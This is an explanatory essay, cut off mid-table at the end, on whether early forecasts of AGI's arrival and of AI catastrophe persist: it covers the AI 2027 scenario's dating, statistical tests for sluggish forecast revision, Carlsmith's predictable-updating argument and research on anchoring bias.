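# Do early guesses about AI's arrival date and dangers persist in later forecasts and policy documents?

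## Where early AI estimates come from and what it means for one to stick

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Most forecasters mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches skilled people at most mental work. People have put dates on human-level AI since 1950, and many now also give a probability that it will lead to catastrophe. These figures often start as one person's judgement in a talk, an interview or a blog comment, and some later appear in surveys, funders' plans and government papers. A figure that persists may have been sound from the start, or it may no longer be supported by the evidence, and it is hard for an outsider to tell which.

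The year 2027 is a recent example. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over the work of AI research during 2027. Within about a year they are superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In one of the two endings, they kill nearly everyone in 2030.

The year in the title of *AI 2027* came from its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. When he and Eli Lifland began the first draft in early 2024, 2027 was his median date, the date by which he thought arrival was 50% likely. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text for a general audience, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they kept the title because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year, the year he thought most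 likely, and because "it would be annoying to change". Lifland similarly said in episode *50* of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety, that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so the team made few changes.

Readers took 2027 as a prediction. On the day the scenario was published, the Center for AI Policy, founded by scenario co-author Thomas Larsen, told policymakers and the public of a potential for catastrophe "in just two years" in *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* (2025). Ross Douthat introduced Kokotajlo on the New York Times podcast Interesting Times by describing a forecast that "some kind of machine god" might be here by 2027. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In November 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-authors added a note to their website saying that 2027 had been the modal year and that their medians were "somewhat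 longer".

Despite the note, several newspapers reported in January 2026 that Kokotajlo had put back his date. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* did mention that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess. Others compared the old modal year with the output of a new model run on median inputs, which is a different statistic, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. That article is from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit Kokotajlo founded to write the scenario. Kokotajlo's own view had changed before publication, but the year on the cover had not.

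### What a date or a probability means

The gap between a modal year and a median date is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that a forecaster, writing at the end of 2025, spreads her probability for the arrival of AGI like this:

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 15% | 23% |
| 2028 | 13% | 36% |
| 2029 | 10% | 46% |
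| 2030 | 8% | 54% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 74% |
| 2036–2050 | 16% | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | |

Her modal year is 2027, since no other year gets as much as 15%. Her median falls halfway through 2030, when the cumulative probability reaches 50%. The two differ because the forecast is skewed toward later years, as AGI cannot arrive in the past but can be delayed by decades. She can truthfully say both that 2027 is the most likely year and that there is a 77% chance of 2027 ending without AGI, but a headline with room for one number will include only one of these statements.

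A forecast by Kokotajlo, which the philosopher Toby Ord describes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, has this shape. It peaks in 2028 but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median is 2030, and its 80% range runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord complains that academics may hope the public will read a named year as a median, while most people read it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining".

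A date also needs a definition of what is supposed to arrive, and the choice of definition can change the date greatly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions, including AI that can do most economically valuable work and AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task. In one 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that gap is probably a framing effect, in which the wording of a question changes the answer.

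Probabilities of catastrophe need the same care. A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. Lifland told AXRP that many of the people who wrote the scenario had been close to 50% on whether misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, would kill all humans. That figure takes the misaligned AI as given. Someone who saw a 40% chance of such an AI gaining control would multiply the two and get a 20% chance of extinction by this route. Reporting the 50% as that person's p(doom) would more than double the 20% figure.

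An anchor is a number people have already seen that pulls their later estimates towards it. (Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" uses the word differently, to mean estimates of the brain's computing power that serve as a yardstick for future computers.) An institutional anchor is a figure that an organisation keeps using as its starting point after the reasons for it have weakened.

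### How much work stands behind a figure

Some of these figures took months to produce, while others came from spoken or written remarks that took a few seconds. Fortune (2025) reported that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, expected AI to surpass humans "in almost everything" within two to three years. The opening of *AI 2027* relies on public predictions by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that AGI would come within five years. Kokotajlo's record, as AI Futures Project reconstructs it, also draws heavily on remarks. His figure for February 2024 comes from a comment about when he expected to need his money. His figure for 2018, a median of 2070, is a guess inferred from a 30% chance by 2040 that he had entered on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The text puts a question mark after it, but a graph shows it like any other point.

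A survey answer takes a little more effort, perhaps a minute or two per question, and the reasons behind it are usually lost. Lifland gave a median of 2038 in a workshop survey in January 2024 and later wrote that he had forgotten exactly why he had moved to that date. Panels take more effort still. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, subject experts and superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) argued over AI risk for months. They still disagreed substantially at the end, as Sarma and colleagues note, but this kind of panel produces arguments that others can check.

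Models look like the most solid source, and their inputs are partly guesses. The timelines model that Lifland published with *AI 2027* starts from measurements by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR estimates a time horizon: the length of task, counted in the hours a skilled person would need, that an AI completes half the time. The model extends that trend until AI can do all the coding in AI research. Everything then depends on the shape of the trend. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, progress is merely exponential. If each doubling takes a fixed fraction *r* of the time the last one took, and the first takes *d* months, then infinitely many doublings take

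*d* + *dr* + *dr*² + … = *d* / (1 − *r*) months,

which is a finite time. With a first doubling of six months, *r* = 0.9 gives 60 months and *r* = 0.8 gives 30. (This simplifies by counting in calendar time; Lifland's models count in inputs to AI research.) A modest change in one parameter halves the wait.

Nobody can yet determine that parameter from the data. Lifland gave 45% weight to steady doubling, 45% to accelerating doubling and 10% to slowing, partly because he favoured acceleration but other people disagreed. To set how sharply the curve should bend, he wrote down whether he thought going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks is easier than going from one-minute tasks to five-minute ones. He did this without looking at what his answers implied for the result, then fitted the curve to them as closely as he could. He also gave some weight to matching past data. Two versions of the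 model predicted full coding automation in 2027 and 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he allowed for the model being wrong.

Putting more work into a forecast does not guarantee a more accurate date. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, while company heads, whose remarks look like the weakest source, were only a little too optimistic. The extra work does leave a record of reasons. If a panel member wrote that AI would stall at some task and it did not, later readers can see which part of the forecast has to change. If a remark came without reasons, they can revise only the number.

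### From a remark to a policy document

An early estimate can begin as a remark, get repeated, enter an organisation's plan and finally reach a policy document. The repetition can be very direct. In 2021 Lifland's timelines were roughly those published by Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy, who gave about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060. Cotra's 2020 report for the same funder gave a median of around 2050. Sarma and colleagues name that report among the models now shaping expectations across research, industry and government, although most of this literature is on blogs and forums.

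An estimate probably becomes harder to change as more work depends on it. A forecaster can revise a comment in a minute. Changing the dates in *AI 2027* would have meant rewriting a nearly finished story, and an organisation that has hired staff or set budgets around a date has even more to redo.

How far the 2027 date itself got along this route is disputed. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI forecasts, argues that the United States has built its "entire national policy" around the idea that AGI is imminent. His evidence is that Vance had mentioned the scenario, that Washington's talking points resembled it, and that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry when Kokotajlo's date moved. This shows that people in government read the scenario and cared about the date, but it falls well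 short of showing that an official plan depended on 2027. Marcus cites no document that contains the year.

The question is whether early figures persist beyond what new evidence warrants. A revision is the change between a source's consecutive forecasts of the same event, and under-reaction means revising by less than the new evidence justifies. A figure's age cannot show under-reaction, but a series of revisions sometimes can, with the right statistical test.

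### Other reasons a figure might last

The simplest alternative explanation is that the figure was right. Marcus wrote that AGI "ain't actually coming in 2027". Then, in November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This supports the date in the scenario's title, but it is poor evidence that an early estimate stuck, because Kokotajlo had moved away from 2027 and returned to it on new evidence, after several published changes in both directions since 2018.

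A forecast may also stay the same because little evidence arrived, or because events went as the forecaster expected. Kokotajlo said his forecast held steady after he joined OpenAI in 2022 because things had gone mostly as he expected. Ord thinks there is not enough evidence to pin down a date, and if he is right, large changes in a forecast would be more suspicious than no change.

Sometimes a forecast date stays the same while the event it refers to changes, which readers could easily miss. In November 2023, Kokotajlo gave 2027 as his median for when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. A few months later, it was his median for AGI. In the November 2026 forecast, it is the date for a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team working without AI. The same forecasters give only a 35–65% chance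 that AI will match top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that faster AI research is evidence about automating AI research. People with longer timelines dispute whether such systems would go on to master every other field.

The last alternative is that a date can look like a lasting consensus, without anyone being stuck on it, if people who expect AGI soon are the ones who join the field, answer the surveys and appear on podcasts. In 2021 Lifland gave less weight to the views around him because he thought people drawn to AI safety tended to be those who already expected AGI soon. By mid-2024 he had moved his own median earlier, which he thinks was at least partly because he spent time among such people. Marcus reports that the podcasters who covered *AI 2027* would not let him voice a rebuttal.

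An estimate that sticks can be wrong in either direction. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to about 75%, so on those measures the scenario's dates were too early. In Todd's comparison, most forecasters' dates were too late. A date of 2050 that stays in a funder's spreadsheet can do as much damage as 2027 in a headline, because it leads people to think they have time. The predicted number of years until AGI can also stick while the date moves. Some studies of past predictions have found that forecasters placed AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they were asked, although Sarma and colleagues caution that this pattern rests on few data.

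## How to tell a stuck estimate from a sound one

Economists can look for under-reaction in a series of forecasts without knowing what the right forecast would have been. Suppose a forecaster gives 2040 as the expected date of AGI, but is fairly sure that by next year she will have moved it to 2036. She already has a reason to believe the earlier date, so she should revise her forecast today. Once she has used everything she knows, only news she cannot foresee can change her forecast, so her possible revisions, weighted by their probabilities, average to zero. Mathematicians call such a series a martingale. If her forecasts keep moving the same way, she may be taking in old news late.

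### Comparing each revision with the last

The economist William Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, turned this property into a test. Take a series of forecasts of one fixed event, such as a country's economic growth in 1985, and write F(t) for the forecast made at time t. The revision is r(t) = F(t) − F(t−1). The test fits the line

r(t) = a + λ·r(t−1) + u(t),

where u(t) is whatever the previous revision does not explain. If the forecaster is using all the information in her own past forecasts, λ is zero. A positive λ means that she tends to follow a move in one direction with another in the same direction, as she would if she had absorbed only part of the news the first time. A negative λ means that she tends to take back part of each move.

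Nordhaus called this property weak efficiency because it requires forecasters only to use their own earlier forecasts. The macroeconomic, energy-consumption and oil-price forecasts he examined mostly lacked it, with 50 of his 51 tests showing positive correlation between revisions. An earlier paper by Nordhaus and Durlauf, *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, examined about 1,200 adjustments that four major forecasters and the consensus made between 1978 and 1982. The forecasters processed shocks slowly and seemed averse to large, rapid changes. Someone who dislikes large changes will tend to split one into several small ones in the same direction.

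A simple model of such a forecaster is

F(t) = k·F(t−1) + (1 − k)·E(t),

where E(t) is the estimate that the evidence supports at time t, and k is the weight left on the old figure. With k = 0 the forecaster goes straight to E(t), and with k = 1 she never moves. Suppose k = 0.5, she starts at 2050, and the evidence points steadily to 2030.

| Forecast | Revision | Error (2030 minus forecast) |
|---|---|---|
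| 2050 | | −20 |
| 2040 | −10 | −10 |
| 2035 | −5 | −5 |
| 2032.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

Each forecast is better than the last, but anyone who saw the first revision and knew her habits could have predicted the other two. Each revision is half the size of the one before, so λ is 0.5, the same as k. To see why this holds more generally, subtract the formula for one period from the formula for the next:

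r(t) = k·r(t−1) + (1 − k)·[E(t) − E(t−1)].

If the changes in E are entirely new information, the fitted line gives k. *Information Rigidities* (Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues, 2014) applied the test to average forecasts of economic growth and got about 0.4 for forecasts made near the end of the target year.

The errors in the table offer another way to find k. In this model, the error that remains after a revision is always k/(1 − k) times the revision, which is why the last two columns match when k is 0.5. If x is the actual outcome, then

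x − F(t) = [k/(1 − k)]·r(t) + [x − E(t)].

The last term is the part of the outcome that nobody could have forecast. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, regressed forecast errors on revisions in this way. If the slope is b, then k = b/(1 + b), so a slope of 1 gives a k of 0.5 and a slope of 4 gives 0.8. They found widespread evidence of slow adjustment among professional forecasters and others, in US and international data.

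This method requires outcomes, and nobody can compute the error in a forecast of AGI's arrival until AGI arrives. For now it can only work on questions that settle quickly, such as next year's benchmark scores. Comparing revisions with earlier revisions avoids this problem. Dovern and colleagues preferred that approach even for economic growth, where outcomes exist, because they didn't have to choose between first official figures and later corrected ones.

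The revision test doesn't require outcomes, but although it detects delayed responses to evidence, it can miss cases where a forecaster dismisses the evidence. For example, a forecaster might see evidence that AGI will arrive in 2030, move her estimate from 2050 to 2044, and never change it again. She has ignored most of the evidence, but there is no second revision to compare with the first. If AGI then arrived in 2030, the error method would reveal the problem: an error of −14 after a revision of −6 gives a slope of 2.3 and a k of 0.7. A date left unchanged in an organisation's plan for ten years is an extreme case. With no revisions to test, it can only be judged by looking at the evidence directly.

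### Slow averages and noisy guesses

An average forecast can move slowly even when everyone who reconsiders moves all the way to the new evidence. Suppose that eight people all forecast 2050 and the evidence then shifts to 2030. Four of them switch to 2030 in the first round, two more in the second and another in the third. The average goes 2040, 2035, 2032.5, the same as in the table. Dovern and colleagues found a milder version of this in 188,639 economic growth forecasts for 36 countries. The average forecasts were much more sluggish than the individual ones, which people updated quite often. A survey median that barely moves may therefore reflect respondents who have not reconsidered the question since the last survey, which is a different problem from attachment to an old number.

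Later studies of revisions had less uniform results than Nordhaus's. In *Analyzing Fixed-event Forecast Revisions*, Franses, Chang and McAleer (2011) found published estimates of λ from about −0.5 to 0.5. λ averaged about 0.4 for the US Department of Agriculture's corn forecasts and about −0.4 for growth forecasts by Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research. Franses and colleagues also thought that researchers had probably overstated how often λ differs from zero, because many of them relied on biased standard errors. Forecasters can produce a positive λ by giving too little weight to the latest news or too much to earlier news, so the cause can't be determined from a positive λ alone.

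The analysis of negative values helps with interpreting casual forecasts. If someone's guess each time is a hunch unrelated to the last, λ is −0.5, because an unusually high guess will probably be followed by a lower one. Random variation like this can hide slow adjustment. A public figure who gives a slightly different p(doom) in every interview could be stuck around an old value and still show no positive correlation between revisions.

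### Dates that recede without bias

An arrival date that always stays about the same number of years away looks stuck, but a forecaster with no bias can produce one too. Suppose she thinks that AGI, if it has not yet arrived, has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it has still not arrived after *n* years is 0.97ⁿ, which reaches one half when

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.97 ≈ 23 years.

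At the end of 2026, the forecaster's median is about 2049. If ten years pass without AGI, the same calculation gives about 2059, so her date moves back a decade even though she has made no mistake. Ord, writing about how long AI agents work before they fail, draws a comparison with radioactive decay, where an isotope's half-life is its median remaining lifespan "starting at any time". Only an exponential survival curve has a constant median remaining lifespan.

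For the mean date, this is consistent with the rule that revisions average out to zero. With a 3% yearly chance, the mean wait is 1/0.03, or about 33.3 years. Over the next year, there is a 97% chance that nothing happens and her mean date moves one year later, and a 3% chance that AGI arrives and the date moves about 32.3 years earlier. These balance because 0.97 × 1 = 0.03 × 32.3. Before AGI arrives, her record contains only the small moves to later dates, because the large move to an earlier date ends the series.

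Expected changes in a median need not cancel out, even in theory. The median of the forecaster in this example would jump only about 22 years earlier if AGI arrived next year, so on average she should expect it to drift later by about 0.3 years per year. Most people who publish AI timelines give medians, so a slow drift towards later dates is weak evidence against their forecasts. It is better to track the probability of arrival by a fixed date. At the end of 2026, she gives a 52% chance of AGI by the end of 2050. That should fall to 35% after ten years without AGI, and if it stayed at 52%, she would need to explain why.

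In some models, the predicted date recedes even faster. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains a 2021 model by Tom Davidson that treats each calendar year as a trial at building AGI, with a constant but unknown chance of success. Each failed year is therefore evidence that the chance is low. The modeller sets how quickly the estimated chance falls by adding a number of imaginary successes at the start. With one imaginary success, the median wait grows by a year for every year without AGI, so the median date moves two years later.

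A constant yearly chance of AGI makes sense only if we learn nothing over the years about how close it is. Someone who estimated 23 years in 2016 and still estimates 23 years now has to believe that a decade of AI progress has not changed the yearly chance. That is possible, but it needs an argument beyond the arithmetic above.

### Predictable changes in p(doom)

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, applied the same reasoning to probabilities of catastrophe in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He had noticed that many people became much more worried whenever a better AI model came out. That makes sense if the model surprised them. If they had expected it to be about that good, they should have been worried already.

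Carlsmith points out that the rule is commonly overstated, because people can often predict the direction of their next change of mind. The possible changes only have to average to zero when weighted by their probability. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to read the result in the newspaper has a 99% chance of becoming one point more confident and a 1% chance of becoming 99 points less confident.

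In his AI example, you think there is an 80% chance that GPT-6, which was hypothetical at the time, will be "scary smart". Your p(doom) would be 50% if it is and 10% if it is not, so your p(doom) today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. After seeing the model, you will probably go up by 8 points, but you have a one-in-five chance of going down by 32. Saying 10% today would be inconsistent with these beliefs, because the 80% chance of a scary smart model contributes 40 points on its own.

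Nobody should think there is more than a 1/*x* chance that their probability of something will later be *x* times as high. If your p(doom) is 1%, you should think it at most 10% likely that you will ever reach 10%. Otherwise those futures alone would put your current p(doom) above 1%. The same limit applies to people who are nearly certain of disaster. Someone at 99.99% gives survival one chance in 10,000, and should think it at most 1% likely that they will ever give it one in 100.

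A low p(doom) can predictably rise by a small amount. In an example Carlsmith credits to the AI researcher Katja Grace, you are in a boat on a river, with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. There is a 10% chance that any waterfall would be big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will tell you so. There is therefore an 80% chance that you will see no sign and raise your estimate of the risk to 10%. People who think AGI is likely but disaster after it unlikely can similarly grow more worried as AGI gets closer, and reasonably so. But the rise in the example is only two percentage points, and a jump to 50% would need a separate explanation.

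Carlsmith's own forecast had this problem. In 2021 he put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of about 8% if such systems were built. When he imagined facing machines that surpassed humans in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be far more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant. He soon more than doubled his estimate, although by his own rule he should have thought such an increase less than 50% likely. He allows that new evidence might have justified the change, but thinks he may simply have been wrong, and says it is best to admit that and move on. He also warns against holding a new estimate down to keep it consistent with an old one. A rule against predictable updating could itself keep estimates stuck if applied too strictly.

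### Measuring how much a belief moves

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a measure that uses the whole history of a probability. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability, and uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If a forecaster updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever the source of the news.

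The probability that two coin tosses both come up heads starts at 1/4, so the initial uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero and total movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, for a total of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. Each case has a 50% chance, so average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

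By this measure, people who under-react to news move their estimates too little, and people who over-react move them too much. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events and could revise their answers at any time. On average, the volunteers moved their estimates about 20% too much. Unlike the economic results, this suggests that people who frequently revise individual probabilities can over-react.

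The measure is much better at detecting estimates that move too much than estimates that move too little. Low movement in a single series is almost no evidence that the estimate is stuck. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who wins an election unless he makes a gaffe on one of the remaining days. If his chance starts at 50% with 100 days left, an observer who sees no gaffe will raise it by well under one point a day until it reaches 100%. Total movement is then about 0.003, against an expected 0.25, even though the observer has updated correctly. Someone whose probability of AGI by 2035 falls by a point or so a year may also be updating correctly.

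The method does not carry over to most published dates. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so its value shows how much room it has to move, but a date has no such limits. A 20-year shift could be an over-reaction from a forecaster who was sure of her date but reasonable from one who thought AGI might take centuries. For mean dates, the expected squared movement equals the expected fall in variance. The calculation is therefore possible if the forecaster publishes a full probability distribution, but most publish only one date.

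### What the tests cannot settle

AI forecasters rarely have long records. If a sound forecaster's revisions are equally likely to go either way, five in a row will go the same way one time in 16, so among 16 such forecasters, one will probably have a record that looks stuck. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who each received 100 signals and gave every signal somewhat too little weight. With records from 100 of these forecasters, a test that compares each change with the previous one detected the underreaction only 14% of the time. With ten records it did so 8% of the time, barely above the 5% rate of false alarms. Their own measure detected it 63% of the time with 100 records and 13% with ten. The few AI forecasters who have published several dated revisions, Kokotajlo among them, have supplied far less data than these simulations used.

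Clements (1996) showed that combining forecasts of several events makes Nordhaus's test more powerful when there are only a few forecasts of each. But this helps only somewhat with AI forecasts, because the release of one impressive model can move a person's dates for automated coding, AGI and superintelligence together, and everyone else's dates on the same day. Twenty people revising in the same direction after the same release may amount to little more than one observation.

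A change of definition can hide a revision or create the appearance of one. Nordhaus's forecasters were predicting a fixed quantity, but the event an AI date refers to can change, as it did with Kokotajlo's 2027. Suppose that new evidence would bring someone's date forward from 2040 to 2032, but they have also adopted a stricter definition of AGI that adds eight years. They will still say 2040 and look stuck. If they return to the old definition for their next forecast, they will seem to have moved their date by eight years without new evidence.

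Evidence can also arrive in runs. If several models in a row are better than a forecaster expected, she can update fully on each one the day it appears and still move her estimate earlier every time. Learning to expect such surprises can take decades, even for someone who updates perfectly. *Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) simulated interest-rate forecasters who updated perfectly on real data but did not know the process that generated the rates. They started in 1951 believing that rates mostly return to normal, which fitted US history under the gold standard. Rates then climbed and fell far outside that experience. Decades later, the simulated forecasters were still making errors in the same direction and still seemed to under-react, much as real professionals did. In a separate simulation where the researchers knew the true process, the forecasters' beliefs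 were still far from it after 70 years. When the starting beliefs erred in the opposite direction, the same perfect updating looked like over-reaction.

AI forecasters face a similar problem, because nobody knows whether AI progress is exponential or accelerating. If it is accelerating, someone who initially gave acceleration a reasonable 20% probability would be surprised repeatedly, move their forecast earlier each time, and fail Nordhaus's test without having mishandled any evidence. Farmer and colleagues note that people learn quickly when a pattern repeats often, as the weather does each year. AGI will arrive only once, so forecasters won't have that repetition to learn from.

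## How a first number pulls one person's judgement: the anchoring experiments

A forecaster's record of revisions can show that she changes her forecasts slowly, but not why. Psychologists can get closer to the cause in the laboratory because they choose the first number themselves and can make sure it contains no information about the right answer.

In the best-known experiment, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, volunteers watched a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at 10 or 65. The experimenters asked each volunteer whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reports a median estimate of 25% from the group that saw 10 and 45% from the group that saw 65. Paying people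 for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

The anchoring index expresses this pull as a fraction. It is the gap between the two groups' median answers, divided by the gap between the anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55 ≈ 0.36.

An index of 0 would mean that the wheel had no effect, and an index of 1 that the answers moved as far as the anchors did. The index is like k, the weight that a slow forecaster gives her old figure, with the number on the wheel in place of her last forecast. If both groups would have given the same answer without the wheel, that answer would be about 34%, assuming that the two anchors influenced the answers equally strongly. Checking that assumption would require a third group that saw no wheel.

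Suppose an interviewer asks some people whether AGI will arrive before or after 2030, and asks others the same question about 2060. With an index of 0.36, the two groups' answers would end up about 11 years apart, even if their knowledge pointed to the same date.

### Why the first number pulls

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor, adjust, and stop too soon. The anchor can be a number that people produce themselves. They gave high-school students five seconds to estimate either 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same product written in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending version and 512 for the ascending one, both far below the correct answer of 40,320. The students had probably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated, and 8 × 7 × 6 gives a higher starting point than 1 × 2 × 3.

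In a later version of this account, people keep adjusting until they reach a value that seems plausible. Someone who finds any AGI date between 2032 and 2060 plausible would stop at 2032 if she started from 2027, and at 2060 if she started from 2070.

A probability stated in the question can also serve as an anchor. In one study, most people preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance, rather than on drawing one from a bag that was half red. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start at 90% and do not adjust down far enough. They thought people overrate the chance that a plan with many steps will finish on time, and underrate the chance of failure in a complex system that fails if any one of its many parts breaks, for the same reason. A quick guess at p(doom) could therefore be too high if the person pictures catastrophe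 as a long chain of events, or too low if they picture many separate routes to it.

The main rival account is what psychologists call selective accessibility. When people consider whether the answer might be 65, they think of facts that support 65, and those facts are still on their minds when they give an estimate. Someone asked about AGI by 2027 might think of recent breakthroughs, while someone asked about 2060 might think of the remaining obstacles.

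The two accounts make different predictions about time. Adjustment takes time, so people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, which covers four studies with 898 people, and published their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. In the first study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true length was above or below a number set at half or twice the correct figure. The high hints raised estimates by about 1,570 km on average. A time limit cut the median time from 266 seconds to 124, but the anchors did not affect the hurried group significantly more.

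That group did not report feeling more hurried than the others, so the first study was a weaker test than it looks. But time limits made no difference in the other three studies either. Two of those studies replaced the usual typed answer with a visual scale or a choice between two options, and in both of them anchoring largely disappeared.

Röseler and colleagues regard selective recall as already falsified by other researchers' work. The results of *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, an experiment with 1,968 people that varied many conditions at once, also fitted it poorly. Anchors had a stronger effect on people whose minds were busy with something else, as expected if adjusting takes effort. However, a 2022 replication that Röseler and colleagues cite found that a busy mind made no difference. Adjustment is better supported than selective recall, but its simplest prediction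 has failed, and nobody has yet shown exactly how anchoring works.

### How large the effect is

Anchoring has held up better than many findings in psychology. In the first Many Labs project (2014), dozens of research groups repeated the same set of published experiments and found strong anchoring effects. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a statistical summary of the research, covers 2,601 measured effects. On average, people who saw a high anchor answered 0.825 standard deviations higher than people who saw a low one. If answers follow a bell curve, a typical answer from the high group is above about 80% of those from the low group.

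Such averages can be inflated because journals prefer to publish positive results. The researchers found extensive bias of this kind, but the effect was still large after they corrected for it. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the same work, reported "only a small" reduction from these corrections. The results also varied enormously, and chance explains only about 6% of that variation. The average is therefore a poor guide to how strong anchoring will be in a particular setting.

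The effect was weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number, or measured something different from the quantity people were estimating. This fits poorly with the result of the wheel experiment, which is famous because its anchors were random. In the metastudy, too, anchors that gave less information about the answer had less effect. People seem to be pulled most by numbers that might be informative.

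Numbers that people just happen to see have almost no effect on their judgement. In one study, volunteers saw a picture of a football player wearing the number 54 or 94 and guessed how likely he was to make a successful tackle in his next game. Those who saw 94 gave higher answers. But a replication of this kind of incidental anchoring found a non-significant effect of 0.04 standard deviations, according to *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* on Ulrich Schimmack's site, Replication Index. A reanalysis of the published studies on the same site found an effect close to zero after correcting for publication bias. Of those studies, 73% had reported a significant result, but the reanalysis estimated that only about 6% of such tests should produce one.

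One stronger result came from auctions of 1,477 classic cars, where the price of one car had a small effect on bids for the next. Those bidders had been paying attention to the earlier price, which was at least relevant to what they were buying. A direct question about whether AGI will arrive before 2027 could affect someone's forecast much more than seeing 2027 on the cover of a report, which probably has little effect.

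*Anchoring in economics*, which combined 53 studies of how much people would pay for something or accept to give it up, found a moderate anchoring effect that was smaller than early studies had reported.

### Experts are not immune

Two experiments are often used to show that expertise does not protect people from anchoring. Northcraft and Neale (1987) gave estate agents different listing prices for the same house, and those who saw a higher price valued the house more highly. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) had legal professionals roll loaded dice before choosing a criminal sentence, and those who rolled higher numbers chose longer sentences.

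The second result is more troubling because a dice roll has no bearing on what sentence is fair. A listing price usually reflects what someone who knows the house thinks it is worth, so an agent has good reason to give it some weight.

Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* summarises a meta-analysis of many legal experiments. The average effect was 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group and 0.91 in studies without one. Part of this gap may arise because two anchors that pull in opposite directions separate people's judgements more than one anchor and no anchor do. The researchers found some signs of publication bias, and preliminary evidence that legal expertise and the anchor's relevance influence the size of the effect.

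People in the metastudy who felt they knew more about a subject were also less affected by anchors. It's unclear how much this would protect AI experts, who, unlike estate agents, can't learn from repeated outcomes.

### Extinction risk as a percentage and as odds

The experiment closest to AI forecasting comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its research director, Ezra Karger, described the experiment in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. FRI first asked members of the public for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. Their median answer for extinction caused by AI was 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the specialists' 3%.

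FRI then asked the same people to fill in the X in "1 in X" and showed them about ten known odds for comparison. These included a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn will become US president.

| Event by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", beside known odds | First answer ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|
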